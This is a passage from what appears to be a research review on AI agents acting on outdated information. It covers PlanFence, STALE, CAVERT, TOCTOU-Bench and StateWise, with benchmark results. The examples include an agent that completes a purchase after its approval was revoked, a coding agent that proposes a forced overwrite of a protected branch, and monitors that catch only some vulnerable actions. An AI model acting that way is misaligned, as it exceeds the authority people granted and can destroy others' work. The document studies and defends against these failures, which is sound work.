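| Situation | Planner used | Executor holds | Owner has | Observation-current | Derivation-current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executor fetches the new requirement but inherits an old plan | 3 | 4 | 4 | Yes | No |
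| The executor receives a new plan but holds an old copy of the requirement | 4 | 3 | 4 | No | Yes |

The canceled order is the first case. In the second case, the plan is sound, but the executor might fill in details from its old copy.

Linearizable memory ensures that an executor gets the latest version of a stored plan at the time of the read (observation currency), but not that the plan is based on current facts (derivation currency). When the facts change and the plan isn't updated, the old plan is still the latest version of its own record.

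### How PlanFence checks a plan

PlanFence, the system that Chen and colleagues built, checks both properties before any action that the developer has marked as protected:

1. When an agent stores a plan, the application attaches links to the exact versions of the records that the planner received.
2. When the action is ready, PlanFence follows those links back to the items that the application has declared relevant. The versions it finds form the *dependency frontier*.
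3. It queries the owners of those items, all at once, for their current versions.
4. If *F* = *C* = *H* for every item, the action goes ahead.
5. Otherwise, PlanFence fetches any record the executor lacks and requests a new plan, which goes through the same check.
6. If the new plan fails too, PlanFence blocks the action. It also blocks if a link is missing or an owner doesn't reply.

The links may pass through other records. If a reviewer writes a review based on version 3 of a requirement and the planner works from that review, PlanFence follows the links through the review to version 3. If the planner used version 4, PlanFence stops there and doesn't follow version 4's link to its predecessor, version 3. PlanFence follows every branch to the end, because one part of a plan may depend on version 3 and another on version 4, in which case it blocks the action.

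Refreshing the executor's memory can't hide an outdated plan, because the plan's links never change. The model also doesn't have to report the versions it used, a task that small models did unreliably in the tests by Zheng and colleagues.

### Tests with inherited plans

Chen and colleagues tested whether missing information caused the failure. They used S-Bus, an existing validator that compares the versions an agent has read with the current ones. The table shows how many of 30 changed requirements each method detected.

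| Method | One agent plans and acts | Another agent inherits the plan |
|---|---|---|
| S-Bus with the acting agent's own reads | 30 | 0 |
| S-Bus with the versions behind the plan | 30 | 30 |
| PlanFence | 29 | 29 |

The executor had read only the new requirement, so S-Bus found nothing out of date. S-Bus detected every change when it was given the planner's input versions. PlanFence's two missing cases were timeouts at startup. PlanFence is therefore no better at detecting conflicts than S-Bus with those versions. Its advantage is that the version information is passed along with the plan, so a later agent can find it without the planner's history or a central registry.

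A current plan can still be a bad one. When nothing changed, two of the 30 recorded decisions were wrong anyway.

In a live test, five agents running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B handled 30 reservation, order and software-deployment tasks. The researchers changed the requirement once, after the planning stage. The second row of the table comes from a later round of tests.

| Method | Correct main action | Task completed |
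|---|---|---|
| Refresh the executor's memory after it chooses an action | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Refresh the executor's memory before it chooses | 28 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Central store that tracks each plan's inputs | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| PlanFence | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |

The first method was bound to fail because the new requirement arrived after the decision. The second is a fairer comparison, and it shows that a model with current information usually detects that an inherited plan no longer fits. Tasks under the second method failed because an auditor agent, which acted after the executor, still had the old requirement and made a wrong correction. PlanFence passed the checked inputs to the auditor. Refreshing every agent's memory before it decided might have worked as well, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

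### When to check

A system can announce every change to all agents as it happens, instead of checking before each action. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches by replaying recorded decisions with delays taken from a mobile network. The table shows the median time coordination added per action.

| Updates per action | Synchronize after each update | PlanFence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52 ms | 143 ms |
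| 1 | 187 ms | 237 ms |
| 4 | 403 ms | 231 ms |
| 16 | 1,196 ms | 227 ms |

Synchronizing is faster than PlanFence when there is about one update per action or fewer, because PlanFence queries the owners even if nothing has changed. At higher rates, announcements pile up, while PlanFence's delay stays between 143 and 237 milliseconds. For comparison, one call to the agents' model took about 600 milliseconds.

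Team size matters too. Let ρ be the number of updates per action, *N* the number of agents, *d* the number of items the action depends on, and ν the number of times PlanFence checks them. If an announcement to one agent takes *a* bytes and a query takes *b* bytes, synchronizing sends more data when

ρ(*N* − 1)*a* > ν*db*

PlanFence therefore sends less data when teams are large or updates are frequent, while synchronizing sends less when actions have many dependencies. The formula covers only the amount of data. Delay doesn't grow in proportion to that amount, because PlanFence sends its queries at the same time.

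Synchronizing less often is faster but unsafe. With four updates per action, synchronizing once every 16 steps cut the delay to 61 milliseconds, but 291 of 330 actions then relied on outdated inputs.

### What PlanFence leaves unprotected

PlanFence checks only the inputs that the application declares. If a shipping plan also depends on an export rule that nobody declared, PlanFence does not detect a change to that rule. It also does not check whether the agent still has authority when the action commits.

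A requirement can also change in the short gap between the last owner's reply and the action. In a test with continuing updates, this happened in one of the 252 actions that passed PlanFence's check, about 9 milliseconds after the reply arrived. Only a check at commit time would prevent this.

PlanFence allows only one new plan, so frequent updates can block an action altogether. The invoice example's formula for the chance of no change, exp(−λ*W*), where *W* is now the replanning time, comes close to the results Chen and colleagues got with artificial replanning delays.

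| Replanning time | Updates per second | Predicted completions, of 30 | Actual completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.25 | 23 | 22 |
| 2 s | 0.25 | 18 | 16 |
| 1 s | 1 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 s | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 s | 2 | 1 | 0 |

By the same formula, an agent that takes a minute to replan would succeed only 37 percent of the time if the requirement changed once a minute on average. All 30 actions still went ahead when unrelated items were updated.

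### STALE: new facts that don't change the answer

PlanFence relies on recorded links, but nobody records links between most facts about a person's life. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant that plans the user's commute should stop suggesting the bike.

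Chao and colleagues call this an *implicit conflict*, in which new information makes an old belief wrong without openly contradicting it. Some conflicts concern a single fact, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, such as the broken leg, a change in one fact affects another.

Their benchmark contains 400 such conflicts, placed in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. It tests each conflict with three separate questions:

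- *State resolution* asks about the old belief directly, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
- *Premise resistance* takes the old belief for granted, as in a request for a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day".
- *Implicit policy adaptation* is an ordinary request that mentions neither fact, such as a commute plan for the week.

A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 95.8 percent of the time. In the table, the number before each slash is for conflicts about a single fact, and the number after it is for conflicts that spread from one fact to another.

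| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
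| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

The first four systems had both the old and the new message in their input, so failed message delivery didn't cause their errors. When asked, Gemini could usually say that a belief was out of date, but it often went along with questions that assumed the belief was still true. This matters for safety because users who have forgotten a warning will phrase their questions as if it didn't exist.

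These models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. Some of the test's conflicts are also debatable. In one, a user who lived in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after dry heat drove it indoors. The model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved, but the user could be on a long trip. In another, a model fails if it writes a bike maintenance plan and ignores the owner's broken leg, though writing the plan is harmless.

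On the premise questions, LightMem, a program that stores and retrieves memories for a model, retrieved the new evidence in 77.5 percent of cases, but 99 percent of the answers in those cases were still wrong. When a new fact arrived, LightMem found the related old entry 60.5 percent of the time, but it marked only 3.3 percent of those entries as needing an update. Old and new facts therefore stayed in memory together, and the model had to choose between them.

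CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, makes that choice when it stores the new fact. It searches for old entries that the fact might affect, including entries on other subjects. A language model then decides whether to keep, replace or retire each one. If an old entry is unsafe to use and nothing has replaced it, CUPMem marks the current value as unknown. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68 percent. The gain was smaller for ordinary requests, where Gemini without CUPMem did better.

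If CUPMem ran in the background to avoid delaying replies, the responder could answer before CUPMem had retired the old entry. Retired entries are also still useful, because a user may ask how they used to get to work. *PACMI* (2026), a later study of outdated memories, therefore doesn't treat an answer as wrong for presenting an old fact as history.

### Judging whether an agent acted on an update

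An investigator may be unable to tell whether an agent acted on an update, even when the agent's memory is complete and correct. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that is told its approval has been revoked and then completes the order anyway. The order succeeds and the approval record correctly reads "revoked", so neither the result nor the memory reveals the mistake.

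They define *execution consistency* in terms of duties. In this example, receiving the revocation creates a duty to cancel the order by a deadline. There are three possible verdicts:

- *No violation*, if the right agent canceled in time and the cancellation stayed in effect.
- *Violation*, if the duty was due and complete records show no valid cancellation.
- *Undetermined*, if the records are incomplete. For example, a missing cancellation may mean only that nobody logged cancellations.

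A timely cancellation fulfills the duty but doesn't excuse the earlier use of a revoked approval, which Yu and colleagues judge separately.

To find out what a log must contain, the researchers compared 398 pairs of runs in which one run fulfilled a duty and the other violated it. In one pair, the agent repaired a security setting in both runs, but a later rollback undid the repair in one of them. A log that includes the repair but not the rollback is the same for both runs. The researchers removed one kind of evidence from each pair, such as whether the agent had received an update, whether its action depended on that update, or whether a repair was still in effect at the deadline. This made the two logs identical in 328 pairs (82.4 percent). Restoring the evidence made 321 of those pairs distinguishable again.

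The researchers chose what to remove, so the result shows what logs need to include but doesn't measure how often real logs omit it. A log has to record both whether an update reached the acting process and whether the process used it.

Human annotators then examined 360 existing agent logs and found 43 with violations, 288 without, and 29 they couldn't classify. In 29 of the 43 logs with violations, an agent had made an unsupported assumption, a category that includes promising a shipment after a failed stock check. Old information wasn't the main cause. One source of the logs contained only failed tasks, so 43 in 360 isn't a general failure rate.

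The researchers also built CAVERT, which uses language models to extract this evidence from a log, then applies fixed rules to reach a verdict. It was right in 87.1 percent of 720 runs, compared with 80.6 percent for a language model given the same duties. When they deleted confirmations and other evidence from a separate set of logs, CAVERT's accuracy fell to 66.1 percent. In 25 of 76 cases with too little evidence to decide, it wrongly reported no violation.

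CAVERT can also block a write and direct the agent to reread the outdated information. In AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated apps, agents recovered from 122 of 180 inserted faults with CAVERT's guidance and from 89 with simpler rules that had the same ability to block writes. On long tasks, agents with CAVERT used about a quarter more tokens and took five seconds longer than agents with no intervention.

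### Agents that act on an old view of a web page

The outdated record is often the agent's own view of a calendar, a website or a screen that other people and programs keep changing. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers on the security of agents' actions and found that only two were mainly about time-of-check to time-of-use failures, in which something changes after it is checked but before it is used.

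One of them, *Mind the Gap*, introduced TOCTOU-Bench, a set of 66 tasks involving banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. The researchers labeled 56 of the tasks as vulnerable to such failures. For example, an agent might find a free calendar slot and book it after someone else has taken it.

They tested three defenses. Rewriting the user's request to discourage such sequences reduced vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. The monitor based on GPT-4o's labels detected 25 percent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's model solutions and 14 percent of those the agent actually planned. Fusing two tools into one cut the average gap between the calls from 1.7 seconds to 0.07, but gives the agent no chance to reason about the first result before acting.

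With all three defenses, the share of executed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12 to 8 percent, a difference of about three tasks in 66 that could be due to chance. The 12 percent may include only the cases the monitor caught, since 14 percent of 55 vulnerable plans is about eight tasks, which is also 12 percent of 66. If so, both figures leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

*Atomicity for Agents* tested ten open-source web-browsing agents on five real websites and nine pages built to change while the agent was thinking. The table shows how many agents failed on each kind of change.

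| What changes | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | An advertisement loads over the link the agent is about to click | 7 of 10 |
| The data | A ticket goes from $500 to $700 when the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
| The time allowed | A one-time login code expires before the agent enters it | 10 of 10 |

The three agents that coped with layout changes select a link or button by its identity in the page's code, so their clicks still reach it if it moves. The others click at fixed coordinates. Selecting by identity doesn't help when the button is the same but the price beside it has changed.

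*Atomicity for Agents* proposes a remedy that records changes to the page while the model is thinking and cancels the action if the page has changed. The researchers added it to one agent and ran 14 cases ten times each. Every case led to a failure without the remedy, and none did with it. Instructing the model to be careful about page updates made no difference.

The remedy added less than 0.05 seconds per step and cut the staleness window from about 10 seconds to about 0.13 seconds. If a page changes at random once a minute on average, the chance that it changes during that time falls from about 15 percent to 0.2 percent. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes the same gap between screenshot and click for agents that control a whole desktop.

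These results count prevented failures but don't measure how many tasks the agent completed. Many pages change constantly for harmless reasons, such as rotating advertisements, and each change can stop the agent and alert the user. *Atomicity for Agents* suggests that browsers could instead accept an action with a condition, such as the identity of the button, and carry out the action only if the condition still holds. For a purchase, the agent's order could state the highest price the user will pay, so the shop can compare it with the current price.

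### StateWise: a stored record that causes the same mistake again

Blocking one bad action doesn't correct the record that led to it. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent whose memory lists a branch, one line of a software project's development, as unprotected, although the project has since protected it. The agent proposes a forced update, which could overwrite other people's work. If the server refuses the update, the wrong record stays in memory, and the agent may propose the same thing in its next task.

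Peng and colleagues looked for similar cases in 100 recorded sessions between coding agents and real users. Using a language model, they found 60 possible cases in which an agent kept using information that no longer applied. Forty remained after a check of the quoted passages and their order. None of these is a confirmed failure, and most came from one family of agents.

StateWise, the system they built, steps in before an action that would change something outside the agent:

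1. It removes or alters one stored record at a time and has the model plan again. If the proposed action changes, the record influenced the decision.
2. It checks whether each influential record is still true. For a fact such as branch protection, it looks at the project itself without changing anything. For a developer's wishes, it asks the developer.
3. It corrects wrong records, and notes where each correction applies and what evidence supports it.
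4. The model plans again, and a separate check examines the new action.

In the example, StateWise corrects the record, and the agent opens a request for others to review its changes instead of forcing them through.

The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 150 coding tasks, including 25 in which the right response was to stop.

| Key record in memory | Correct outcomes | Runs with an unsafe action |
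|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

A single wrong record caused an unsafe action in more than 40 percent of runs. Deleting the record made the agent safer but not much more useful, because the agent then lacked a fact it needed. StateWise did better than a correct memory alone, perhaps because it also checked other records and could ask questions. Zero unsafe actions in 150 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2 percent.

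Simpler safeguards were less effective. Asking a person to approve each action prevented all unsafe actions, but only 36 percent of outcomes were correct. When told to refresh its information before acting, the agent reached correct outcomes 42 percent of the time and took unsafe actions in 15.3 percent of runs. The agent decided what to look up, and it refreshed something in only 105 of 150 runs.

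Corrections also carried over to later tasks. In 32 sequences of four tasks, the researchers erased the conversation and reset the project files between tasks but kept the memory. After StateWise had a chance to correct the record in the first task, the agent handled 92.7 percent of the later tasks correctly, compared with 1 percent when the wrong record stayed in place.

Each test case had only one defective record, whereas a real project may have several that conflict. Testing records one at a time requires extra calls to the model. A branch could also become protected just after StateWise checks it. Simulated developers answered StateWise's questions, but a real developer may reply late or not at all, in which case StateWise has to stop the action.
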